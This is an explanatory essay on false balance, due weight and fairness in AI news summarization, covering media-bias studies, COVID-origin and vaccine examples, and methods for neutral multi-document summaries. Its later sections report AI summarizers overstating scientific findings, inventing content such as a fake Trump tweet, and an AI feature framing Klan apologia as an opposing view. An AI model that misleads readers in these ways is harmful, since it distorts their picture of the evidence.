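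### Four theories of democracy

The choice of shares also depends on what news is supposed to do for citizens. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, make this explicit for news recommenders, the programs that choose which articles to show each reader. They propose five measures:

- Calibration: how closely the recommendations match the topics and style the reader prefers.
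- Fragmentation: how little the stories shown to different readers overlap.
- Activation: how emotional the articles are.
- Representation: how far the mix of positions is from a chosen target.
- Alternative Voices: how often people from minority groups appear, compared with how often they appear in all the available articles.

The right score on each measure depends on which theory of democracy a news organization follows.

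| Theory | What news should do | Space for each position | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Help readers pursue their own interests | No fixed rule | Whatever the reader prefers |
| Participatory | Prepare citizens to take part in politics | In proportion to its presence in society | Some emotion |
| Deliberative | Help people compare arguments | Equal | Calm and impartial |
| Critical | Challenge those in power | More for rarer positions | Emotional and provocative |

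For the 12 articles on the wage bill, the participatory and deliberative theories lead to the two conflicting rules. The critical theory requires inverted shares, for example by making each side's share inversely proportional to its number of articles. That would give the left 15% of the space, the right 34% and the center 51%, although center outlets are hardly marginalized. A position can be rare in the coverage because its supporters lack power or because few people find it convincing, and the number of articles doesn't show which.

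Vrijenhoek and colleagues measure Representation with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which ignores how similar two positions are. The Wasserstein distance accounts for similarity, so moving space from left to right counts twice as much as moving it from left to center. This makes it better for positions with a natural order, such as a minimum wage of $15, $17 or $20. For positions without one, such as banning a data center or waiting for a study, any distances between them would be arbitrary, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence is easier to justify.

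Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider no theory better than the others and leave the choice to each news organization. The deliberative theory seems to fit a summary of a dispute best, because a reader who asks what the two sides say wants to compare their arguments. A sentence about polls or votes can address the participatory theory's concern with how common each position is.

None of the measures corrects for a poor search. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that most of them compare the recommendations with the articles available, so they don't detect bias in those articles. If a search misses every article by a restaurant owner, a summary can match the remaining articles perfectly and still leave the owners out.

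### What a count of sources misses

A summary can cite three sources on each side of the wage bill and still favor one side, for example by giving each of the supporters' sources two sentences and covering all three of the opponents' sources in a single sentence. Counting sources would miss this difference, as would the Citation Preference Index, which records only which article a model cites. Also counting the words or sentences given to each position would reveal it.

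Word counts don't measure the effect of order. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) improves the earlier recommender measures by giving less weight to items further down a list, because readers are less likely to see them. This weighting can also be applied to a summary. Suppose three sentences for the wage bill come before three against it. If each sentence counts for 1 divided by its place in the summary, the supporters get 75% of the weight with half of the sentences. Nobody has shown that readers' attention to a short summary falls this steeply, so checking whether the same side usually comes first matters more than the exact figure.

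News coverage can also mention someone without explaining much about what they want. Election Analysis' *Polls over policy in UK-wide TV news coverage of Elections* reports that the Scottish National Party and Labour each got ten substantial references in UK-wide television coverage of the 2026 Scottish election. Its title suggests that this equality didn't ensure viewers heard much about the parties' policies. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in Alternative Voices, which counts a person from a minority group even if the article presents that person only from someone else's perspective.

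Framing can favor one side even when the sources, length and order are fair. A summary might say that economists "showed" the bill would raise pay while restaurant owners "complained" it would eliminate jobs, although both estimates come from the same budget office.

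## Disputes in which the evidence favors one side

Equal space creates false balance when the evidence strongly favors one side. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the study that made this complaint famous, compared news coverage of global warming mainly with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It used a random sample of 636 news articles published from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers: *The Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*.

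In the sample, 340 articles dealt with the human contribution to warming. Of these, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural fluctuations explain all the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasized the human contribution, and this coverage was closest to the scientific reports. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% emphasized doubts about it. The difference between the newspaper coverage and the scientific reports was statistically significant in every year from 1990 on.

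A count of articles can't show what readers came to believe. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a post on the blog Inkstain, objects that surveys had repeatedly found strong public acceptance of the scientific consensus on greenhouse gases. *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes climate regulation, calls the study's argument a case for censorship. But the study complains about how much weight newspapers gave skeptics, and the charge would better fit a demand to exclude them.

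Major newspapers have largely stopped giving natural and human causes of climate change equal weight. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, classified 4,856 articles that 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries published from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 that expressed a view on the causes of climate change, 90% matched the scientific consensus, 5.6% gave natural causes equal weight, and 4.2% denied or played down the human role. The share matching the consensus was lowest in 2010, at 82%, shortly after hackers released climate scientists' emails, and highest in 2015, at 96%.

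The later sample includes editorials and letters, which the earlier one did not, and leaves out two of the four original newspapers. But *The New York Times* is in both, and only 7% of its articles in the later sample were misleadingly balanced. McAllister and colleagues note that other researchers still cite the 2004 study as evidence of a current problem, and they argue that the claim that "balanced" coverage dominates should be dropped.

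An AI summarizer could bring the problem back if it searched these newspapers for the cause of climate change and took one article from each side. Half of its sources would then represent a position found in 4% of the articles.

### What balanced articles do to readers

Dixon and Clarke (2013) tested whether balanced coverage changes beliefs. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, they randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only the claims against it, one gave only the claims for it, and one covered an unrelated subject. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. A statistical analysis suggested that believing experts were divided made readers less certain. *The effect of falsely balanced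 reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) reports a companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, in which readers of the balanced article were also less likely to plan to vaccinate their future children.

Terzian argues in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* that balanced coverage can mislead even careful readers about whether experts agree. Readers assume that an outlet tells them what is relevant. If it reports that one guest says climate change is real and another says it isn't, readers know that both can't be right, so they look for a reason to include both. They may naturally conclude that experts haven't settled the matter. The outlet may only have meant to expose the second guest as unreliable, but many readers can't know that. Terzian therefore holds the outlet responsible for this mistake, which it could have foreseen.

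An obvious remedy is to tell readers how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this under unusually favorable conditions. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements about economics and a table showing how a panel of leading economists had responded to it:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
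|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median wages stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

About half of the participants saw only the table. The rest also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. The comments made little difference for the two statements that divided the panel. For the two with strong agreement, people who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts, even though the exact percentages were on the same screen. They were also less likely to say that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

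The effect was small. The comments' blurring of the difference between the two kinds of statement accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement (a partial eta squared of 0.028). In three similar experiments with film reviews, participants who saw the most positive and most negative review of each film were worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest difference comes from the experiment in which participants had to rate each quoted review, so quotations may do more harm when people pay attention to them. In that experiment, participants' impression that critics disagreed in general also grew, by about 1.1 standard deviations.

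Koehler's table also shows that quoting one economist from each side fairly represents the panel's views on the minimum wage and jobs but badly misrepresents its views on a carbon tax. A summarizer that pairs experts by default, without checking how expert opinion is divided, will be accurate only by chance.

### Whether a statement about the evidence repairs the damage

A clear statement of where the evidence points seems to undo more of the damage than a table does. Imundo and Rapp's *When Fairness is Flawed* (2021) found in three experiments on climate change that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when presented alongside a consensus view and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence did not lower their estimates, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus. The statement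 emphasized the broad agreement among experts, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021).

Koehler's result is compatible with this one. He found that quoting a dissenter did some harm even when everyone being compared knew the experts' views. Imundo and Rapp found that a strong statement afterward can offset such harm. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reports a result between these two, in which showing how experts divide between the views removed some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims can cause.

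A summary could also quote more experts on the stronger side, an approach Koehler suggested testing. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments on this approach with 887 participants, nearly all German university students. Participants read about an invented disease and its vaccine, then watched a mock television debate with either three scientists against three vaccine deniers or five against one. In some versions a scientist answered the deniers' claims, and in others the scientists stayed silent. In the last two experiments, some participants first read a warning about false balance.

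The table shows how much of the variation in people's changing intention to get vaccinated each measure explained, with the other measures held apart:

| Measure | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist answers the deniers' claims | 7.8% | 12.9% |
| A warning about false balance before the debate | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Five scientists against one denier, instead of three against three | Under 0.1% | 0.6% (not significant) |

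Adding scientists had no measurable effect, even in the third experiment, where all of them spoke. The warning helped a little, and answering the claims helped most. This suggests that an AI summary won't correct a misleading impression by linking to five experts and one dissenter. A sentence explaining why most experts reject the dissenter's claim is likely to do more.

Stating the consensus also has limits. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), telling 10,527 people about the consensus reduced their misperceptions of it by 0.47 standard deviations but only slightly strengthened their own belief in climate change. Rode (2022) describes research in which climate skeptics, especially Republicans and independents, reacted to consensus messages with more resistance, which typically includes anger and counterarguments. A summary that gives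 the evidence as well as the conclusion may provoke less resistance, though these experiments don't settle whether it does.

### Due weight as a rule

Wikipedia has the most developed version of due weight, a policy that tells editors to represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Editors should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works, and a significant minority view by naming prominent people who hold it. A view held by only a tiny minority generally gets no space in an article on the wider subject. Editors are to judge how common a view is by its presence in reliable sources, regardless of how many members of the public or Wikipedia editors hold it.

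The space a view deserves also depends on the subject of the article. Wikipedia leaves the modern belief that the planet is flat out of its article on the Earth, but describes it at length in a separate article that makes clear the belief is false. Likewise, a chatbot should give the vaccine theory a sentence at most when a reader asks what causes autism. But if the reader asks why some parents distrust vaccines, it should explain the theory properly, including where it came from and what its supporters find convincing.

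The BBC adopted a similar rule after criticism of its science coverage. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then its governing body, published a review by the geneticist Steve Jones. He praised much of the coverage but found that the BBC sometimes applied its impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention. According to a 2014 follow-up, which Koehler quotes, journalists should try to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and make it clear to audiences. PsyPost reports that the BBC also trained staff not to invite people with fringe views just to seem balanced.

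The BBC had trouble applying the rule. In 2018, a local BBC station still staged a debate on whether climate change is real, a case Terzian discusses. Later that year, the BBC's head of news sent staff guidance saying they did not need a "denier" to balance a debate on the subject. An AI developer who puts "avoid false balance" in a prompt should expect the same difficulty, because the model still has to recognize which disputes the instruction applies to.

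Due weight resembles giving each side a proportional share, with the proportions based on reliable sources or evidence, but a short summary usually can't achieve it by dividing space. To match the economists' views on a carbon tax, it would need about 46 supporting comments for every opposing one. It has to state the proportion instead, for example by reporting that 93% of the panel agreed and 2% disagreed. If it mentions the 2%, it should also give their reason and the majority's answer.

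### Splitting a mixed dispute

Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who considers equal treatment a basic check on bias in political and social controversies but a source of error when reporters apply it to scientific questions. Many disputes contain both kinds of question, so an AI that applies one rule to the whole story will treat part of it wrongly.

School vaccine mandates are a good example. Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill to end the requirement that children be vaccinated against measles before starting school. A summarizer that gives half its space to each side will probably include a doctor who calls the vaccine safe and an activist who blames it for autism. It should instead separate the questions:

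| Question | Kind of question | How the summary should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measles vaccine cause autism? | Factual, with strong evidence | State that research has found no link, and mention the claim only with that evidence |
| Does it have other side effects? | Factual, with strong evidence | Give the known risks and how common they are |
| Do mandates raise vaccination rates? | Factual, with less certain evidence | Report the estimates and why they might be wrong |
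| Should the state keep unvaccinated children out of school? | Values | Give each position's best argument comparable space |

The evidence is lopsided on whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found that autism was no more common among those who had received the vaccine. A summary should still mention that the vaccine causes a fever-related seizure in roughly one of every 3,000 to 4,000 children, because leaving this out gives opponents a fair reason to distrust the summary.

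The third question needs more caution. After California ended exemptions based on personal belief, the share of kindergartners with all required vaccines rose from 92.8% to 95.6% in a year. The state was also cracking down on schools that admitted children with incomplete records, so the law may not account for the whole increase. A summary should report both the increase and the crackdown.

No study can answer the last question, whether schools should require vaccination. One parent may think the state should protect children who are too ill to be vaccinated, while another may think it shouldn't force a medical procedure on children as a condition of attending school. The second parent may have vaccinated her own children. If the summary quotes the activist as the voice against the mandate, it attributes a false argument to her side and omits her real one. False balance on the factual question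 can therefore be unfair to the side it was meant to include.

The opposite mistake is to treat agreement about facts as settling the policy. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accuses Boykoff and Boykoff of this. It accepts that newspapers had a false-balance problem in describing climate science. But the Boykoffs' study also compared newspaper coverage of what governments should do with what it described as scientists' general agreement on "mandatory and immediate action". Scientists can estimate the damage a delay would cause, but other citizens have an equal say in whether to accept higher energy prices for faster emissions cuts.

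The two kinds of question still affect each other, because a mandate would be much harder to defend if the vaccine were dangerous. So a summary should give the evidence on safety first and then the arguments about compulsion. It should also not let either side's argument rest on a factual claim the summary has just called false.

### The case against deferring to consensus

Critics of due weight can cite cases in which the authorities were wrong. In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public, under the label "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. It later recognized that the virus spreads through the air. A summarizer that followed the WHO in March 2020 would have presented scientists who correctly said the virus was airborne as a fringe.

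The origin of the COVID-19 virus is a stronger example, because scientists declared a consensus before the evidence could support one. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned suggestions of a non-natural origin as conspiracy theories. Peter Daszak, who organized it, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure of his interests 16 months later. In March 2020, five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Messages released in 2023 showed that the lead author had privately considered a laboratory escape likely weeks before the paper was published. He says new evidence changed his mind.

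The origin of the COVID-19 virus remained an open question, although news coverage often treated it as settled and Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made for several months in 2021. In January 2025, the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data China had not shared. In a 2024 survey of 168 experts by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the average estimate was a 77% chance of a natural origin and a 21% chance of a research accident. On those figures, the laboratory theory is a substantial minority position.

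Political pressure can also change what an authority tells the public. In November 2025, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, said he had ordered the change. Schuster and colleagues found that AI models tend to give more weight to government agencies than to newspapers. A system that relies on official sources could therefore have changed its answer overnight without any new research.

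Counting experts can also overstate how much independent support a position has. Scientists read the same papers, apply to the same funders and may keep quiet about doubts that could harm their careers. A hundred signatures on a letter may therefore rest on the work of one research group, just as five newspaper articles may reprint one agency report.

Finally, someone must decide which questions are settled, and for AI summaries unusually few people make that decision. Newspapers each made their own, so a reader who disagreed with one could buy another. If a company's system wrongly treats a question as settled, it can repeat the error in millions of answers, and readers won't see the articles that might have corrected it. The people who decide may also share the politics of the experts they trust, a complaint critics already make about outlet ratings.

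### Replies to the objections

Even if each side gets equal space, someone has to decide which claims count as a side. Almost nobody would give half of an article on satellites to people who think the Earth is flat. Equal space also gives interest groups a reason to manufacture a second side. A tobacco company wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." The industry didn't need to win the argument about smoking and cancer, because a reporter who quoted both sides would make it look unresolved.

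Nor does the possibility of error justify treating both positions as equally likely. Suppose that a summary leads readers to put the chance that an expert consensus is right at 95%, while one with equal space leads them to put it at 50%. A standard way to score such estimates is the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If consensus claims turn out false in a fraction f of cases, the expected errors are:

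Error at 95% = (1 − f) × 0.05² + f × 0.95² = 0.0025 + 0.9f

Error at 50% = 0.5² = 0.25

An impression of an even split would be more accurate only if expert consensus were wrong in more than 27.5% of cases. The failure rate is surely much lower for long-established findings. For claims about a virus that scientists have known about for ten weeks, it could easily be higher, and 95% confidence would be far too high.

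The best reply to the COVID-19 example is therefore to apply due weight more strictly. Before treating a question as settled, a system should check whether several independent kinds of evidence agree, whether experts without a stake in the answer accept it, and whether they have addressed the exact question. The evidence on vaccines and autism passes these checks, since researchers in several countries have studied large numbers of children over many years. The natural-origin theory did not pass in March 2020, because scientists had little evidence from Wuhan and the main statement came from people with an interest in the answer. The same checks keep a system from being misled by the change to the CDC's website, because the agency changed its wording although the studies had not changed.

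This reply is only partly convincing. Daszak's role was not widely known at first, and a system searching in April 2020 would have found two leading journals and most major newspapers in agreement, so it would probably have called the question settled. It could still have limited the damage by attributing and dating the claim. "Five scientists argued in March 2020 that a laboratory origin was implausible" would remain true even if "The virus has a natural origin" proved false. Systems that write a new answer for each reader can also change a verdict as soon as the evidence changes, which printed newspapers cannot do.

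A summary can also give a dissenting view due weight without giving it half the space. A sentence naming the dissenters and their best evidence lets curious readers look into the view further. Leaving a view out completely makes sense only if it has no serious support, and even then the system should explain it to anyone who asks.

### When one side's outlets are less reliable

Evidence can favor some outlets, as well as some positions, over others. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted a hashtag supporting Donald Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 election. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

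To test whether the result depended on left-leaning experts deciding which sites were low-quality, the researchers repeated the analysis with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and again with ratings from Republicans alone. The Trump group still shared more low-quality news. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news. The researchers conclude that a politically neutral rule against misinformation should be expected to affect conservatives more often.

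This differs from the survey data from Wenzel Neves and colleagues, in which Republicans tended to trust outlets less when a professional rater scored them as more credible. The choice of outlets probably explains much of the difference. Republicans may distrust CNN and still recognize that a site full of invented stories is worse.

The study by Mosleh and colleagues measures what people share, so it doesn't show that every right-leaning outlet is unreliable. The newspaper data from McAllister and colleagues give a better idea of what happens when a summarizer picks one outlet from each side. *The Guardian*, on the left, was accurate about the causes of climate change in 95% of its relevant articles. The table pairs it with three British newspapers on the right, treating errors in the two papers as independent:

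| Newspaper paired with *The Guardian* | Its accurate share | Chance that at least one of two random articles is inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| *The Times* | 88.6% | 16% |
| *The Daily Telegraph* | 81.4% | 23% |
| *Daily Mail* | 72.5% | 31% |

Two articles from *The Guardian* would carry a 10% risk. Choosing sources by political lean therefore reduces accuracy here, but which right-leaning newspaper is chosen matters more than whether one is included. Replacing the *Daily Mail* with *The Times* removes about 70% of the added risk.

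These figures include opinion pieces and letters, and they cover only one subject, on which conservative outlets did worse. The ranking could differ on another scientific subject, such as the safety of nuclear power. A system should therefore hold every article's claims to the same standard of accuracy before it considers political lean. If few right-leaning articles on a story pass, it should look harder for reliable ones, or take the right-leaning position from a speech or guest column, instead of lowering the standard.

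A fair standard can produce an uneven mix of outlets, so unequal numbers alone don't prove that a system is biased. But only an enormous difference in quality would justify the ratio of about 20 to 1 that Yang found in Perplexity's citations.

### False balance and false certainty in AI systems

The best-known case of false balance by an AI news product comes from the *Los Angeles Times*. On March 3, 2025, the newspaper introduced "Insights", an AI feature that labeled the political lean of opinion pieces, summarized them and added different views. Journalists did not review its text before publication. Gustavo Arellano had written a column marking 100 years since voters in Anaheim, California, removed Ku Klux Klan members from their city council. The feature added that local historical accounts sometimes presented the 1920s Klan as a response to "societal changes rather than an explicitly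 hate-driven movement". After a *New York Times* reporter drew attention to this, the newspaper removed the feature from the column.

Arellano himself defended the sentence as accurate, because people in the area had long played down what the Klan was. The AI's sentence also included the caveat that such accounts minimized the Klan's threat. The main fault was therefore in the product's design. Because the section had to offer different views on every column, it presented a report about people excusing the Klan as the Klan's side of the story. The simplest fix is to leave the section empty when no serious opposing view exists.

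Models may be less prone to false balance when nobody asks for a second side. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether three small open models from 2024 retreat into false balance when a user doubts established science. The models gave 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution to users who ranged from neutral to strongly skeptical. Scores for false balance stayed near zero. With climate skeptics, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of phrases asserting the consensus rose from 0.066 to 0.185. A separate judge found its answer to the skeptic more assertive than its answer to the neutral user in 63.6% of pairs.

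The same model did worse on vaccines, where its rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker when the user was skeptical. After five rounds of growing skepticism about climate change, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated established facts less firmly. A developer who tests only single questions about climate change could miss failures on vaccines or in longer conversations. These models are much weaker than current ones, and they answered from memory instead of summarizing articles, so the results may not apply to today's news products.

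Becoming more assertive when a user objects helps only if the model is right. On the origin of COVID-19, it would convey false certainty. Existing research suggests this is a common fault in AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Some models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26 to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for human ones. Typically, a model turned a finding about the patients in one study into a claim about patients in general. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

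A summary of the minimum-wage bill could fail in the same way. The budget office might estimate that the bill would eliminate 15,000 jobs, with a range from almost none to 30,000. If a model reports only that the bill "will eliminate 15,000 jobs", it favors the bill's opponents, even if the summary gives both sides equal space.

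## Writing one summary from opposed articles

Once a system has chosen its articles and decided how much space each position gets, it can merge the articles into one neutral summary or write a separate summary for each side. Most research on merging articles trains models to imitate neutral summaries that people wrote.

### Learning from human-written summaries

*NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task of merging slanted articles into a neutral text. The researchers collected 3,564 sets of articles from AllSides. Each set covers one event with an article from the left, one from the center and one from the right. AllSides also publishes a short neutral summary of each event, called a roundup. The researchers trained BART, a 2019 language model, to produce the roundup from the three articles.

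The articles in a set differ in which facts they include and how they word them. Of the three headlines about Trump holding back military aid to Ukraine, only the right-leaning one mentioned the administration's "corruption concerns" and its complaint about a media "frenzy". It also said the aid had "stalled", which sounds worse than "put on hold".

Lee and colleagues noticed that a headline usually reveals its article's slant, so their model writes a neutral headline first and then the body. Because the model writes both as one continuous output, the headline influences every sentence after it. A wrong headline can therefore spoil the rest of the summary, which happened in some of the cases they checked.

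To measure loaded language, the researchers used a lexicon that rates words from 0 to 1 for valence (how positive they are) and arousal (how intense they are). A summary's score is the total arousal of its words that have a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35 and don't appear in AllSides' roundup. Suppose a summary says that "furious" café owners expect the minimum-wage bill to "destroy" jobs, and the two words have arousal ratings of 0.9 and 0.8. The score is 1.7. If the roundup also uses "destroy", the score falls to 0.9. In a check on 50 pairs of summaries, the score agreed with human judges 80% of the time about which summary was more biased.

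The original articles scored 10.40 on average, and the headline-first model's summaries scored 2.53. A version without the headline step scored 2.85, so most of the improvement came from imitating the roundups. But the score adds up loaded words instead of averaging them, so a shorter text scores better even if its language is just as loaded, and some of the drop from 10.40 is due to the summaries' length.

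A summary with a low score can still be wrong. In one example, the House Judiciary Committee had requested documents from 81 people and organizations close to Trump. The headline-first model used calm, neutral language but attributed the request to the Intelligence Committee. Models can also add slant that none of the articles contain. One model trained on ordinary news summaries invented a tweet in which Trump attacked "the fake news media".

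### Training on opposite extremes

Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, gave BART a second exercise. Besides learning to write the roundup, it learned to produce the right-leaning article from the left-leaning one and the reverse. Training reduces a measure of the model's errors, called the loss:

Total loss = summary loss + λ × polarity loss

The summary loss measures how badly the model predicts the roundup, and the polarity loss measures how badly it predicts each article from its opposite. λ sets how much the polarity loss counts, and values of 0.7 or 1 generally worked best. A model that reads a left-leaning report on the wage bill can guess that the right-leaning report will mention Tuesday's vote, but not which café owner it will quote. The researchers expected predicting opposite articles to make the model concentrate on what both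 share.

The best version, trained on the left-right pairs whose vocabulary differed most, lowered the loaded-language score from 2.53 to 1.78. When the pairs could also include center articles, the score was 1.97. Bang and colleagues explain that left and right articles are at opposite ends, so they show the model more clearly what partisan writing adds. A center article contrasts less with either side and has some framing of its own. Training in only one direction, rather than both, gave scores of 2.33 and 2.47, not much better than without the exercise.

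Human judges compared 30 of the new summaries with those from the headline-first model. They found the new summary less biased in 53% of cases and the two equally biased in 23%.

The sample summaries show a serious problem. If a model keeps only what both sides report, either side can remove a fact from the summary by ignoring it. When Trump visited a church near the White House in 2020, the left-leaning headline said officers had fired tear gas at "peaceful protesters" to make way for a "photo op". The right-leaning one said Trump had paid homage to a church "burned in riots". The best model wrote, "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests." It replaced "riots" with a milder word but dropped the tear gas, which the center headline had also mentioned.

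The same model lost even more information from a set of articles whose headlines disagreed about how well Democrats would do in the 2018 midterms. It wrote, "Midterm elections in the U.S. Election."

A system can tone down the wording without dropping facts. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used ChatGPT to rewrite the headlines and subheadings of ten MSNBC opinion articles. This made conservatives more receptive to the articles, although language models overestimated the effect. The researchers also asked 87 Republicans and conservatives whether each rewritten version kept the core information and whether any factual claim had changed. Comparing a merged summary with its source articles in a similar way could have caught the omission of the tear gas.

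### A map of events across articles

Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to show the model where the articles' framing differs before it writes the summary. Their system finds the events in each article and connects them in a graph. Within an article, it records whether two mentions refer to the same event, which event came first, and whether one event caused or is part of the other. It also links mentions of the same event across articles. An event in all three articles probably belongs in the summary, while an event in only one may reflect that outlet's choice of facts.

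The system also labels events with moral judgments. There are five pairs of labels, such as care and harm or authority and subversion, plus a label for events without a moral judgment. In one example, three articles cover a court's refusal in 2017 to restore Trump's ban on travelers from seven Muslim-majority countries:

| Article | What it emphasizes | Moral labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Vice President Pence promises to use "all legal means" to restore the ban and protect Americans | Fairness, care |
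| Left | Trump challenges the constitutional checks on his power | Subversion |
| Center | The court rejects the request, and migrants take the opportunity to enter the country | None |

The model receives the graph in two forms. One is a pair of text tables in the prompt, listing the events with their moral labels and the relations between them. The other is an embedding, a list of numbers that a second neural network computes from the graph and feeds directly into the model. Developers can't add an embedding to a closed model such as GPT-4, so Lei and Huang instead asked the GPT models to write their own descriptions of the events and relations before writing the summary.

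They measured loaded language with the score from *NeuS*. They also trained a classifier on articles with AllSides labels and used it to estimate the probability that a summary was left-wing or right-wing instead of centrist. In the table, "polarization" means this probability. LED is a model designed for long texts.

| Model | Loaded language without graph | Loaded language with graph | Polarization without graph | Polarization with graph |
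|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2.81 | 2.46 | 30.3% | 27.9% |
| LED | 2.45 | 1.97 | 32.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4 | 5.34 | 3.60 | 75.9% | 31.8% |

The large gain for GPT-4 is misleading, because the prompt with the graph also contained a sample summary to imitate. Lei and Huang tested the sample without the graph on GPT-3.5. Polarization fell from 77.3% to 44.3% with the sample alone and to 32.4% with both the sample and the graph, so the sample accounted for almost three-quarters of the drop. Llama-2 and LED were trained on AllSides' roundups, so their smaller gains are better evidence of the graph's effect.

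The moral labels are unreliable, since the classifier that assigns them had an F1 score, which combines missed labels and false ones, of only 41 out of 100. Yet adding only these labels to Llama-2 lowered its loaded-language score to 2.51, nearly as much as the full graph did. The labels may help mainly by drawing the model's attention to the events, but the study didn't test this.

Two graduate students also judged summaries of 50 sets of articles. They found no invented content in 84% of Llama-2's summaries with the graph and 68% without it. GPT-4 reached 90% without the graph. It was also the best at including the important content, although its language was more loaded.

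The travel-ban example shows how hard it is to judge such improvements. Without the graph, Llama-2 wrote that a federal judge in Seattle had blocked the ban and that Trump "challenged the constitutional check", repeating the left-leaning article's framing. A Seattle judge had blocked the ban, and an appeals court in San Francisco then refused to restore it, but Lei and Huang count the Seattle judge as an invention because the articles mention a court in San Francisco. With the graph, Llama-2 dropped the partisan phrase but attributed both decisions to one court. It also left out Pence's argument about protecting Americans and the objection about constitutional checks, so a reader wouldn't learn what the two sides disagreed about.

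### Whose idea of neutral

All three merging methods depend on AllSides. It labels the articles as left, center or right, and the models are trained to write roundups like its own. The loaded-language score ignores any word that appears in the AllSides roundup, so a model that copied all of AllSides' slanted wording would get a perfect score of 0. Lei and Huang's polarization classifier was also trained on AllSides labels. The tests therefore measure how well a model imitates AllSides' idea of neutral, and can't show whether that idea is right.

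For the church visit, AllSides' headline was "Controversy Surrounds Trump Church Visit, Dispersal of Protesters". Some readers would call "dispersal" neutral, and others a euphemism for firing tear gas. A model that used the words "tear gas" might get a worse score than one that omitted them, because they aren't in that headline.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that automatic methods replace the articles' known bias with bias from the human-written data or the model itself. They recommend showing readers the original articles alongside the summary. An earlier graph method, *Open-Domain Event Graph Induction for Mitigating Framing Bias* (2023), ignores words from the center article instead of words from a roundup. This avoids relying on one organization's writers, but the standard then depends on which outlet is in the center.

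Newer models can write a fluent summary without this training, but the GPT-3.5 result suggests that a single sample in the prompt can lead a model to copy much of its author's style. A developer should therefore choose samples as carefully as training data. It would help to collect roundups of the same events from several organizations with different politics and check whether a system's scores depend on whose roundup is used as the target.

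### One summary for each side

In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had models write a separate summary for each side instead of one merged summary. Their dataset, PoliSum, covers 907 controversies from The Flip Side, which collects political commentary and summarizes each side's view. A model receives about ten passages, roughly half from each side, and writes one sentence on what the left thinks and one on what the right thinks. The passages have no political labels, so the model has to infer which side each one supports.

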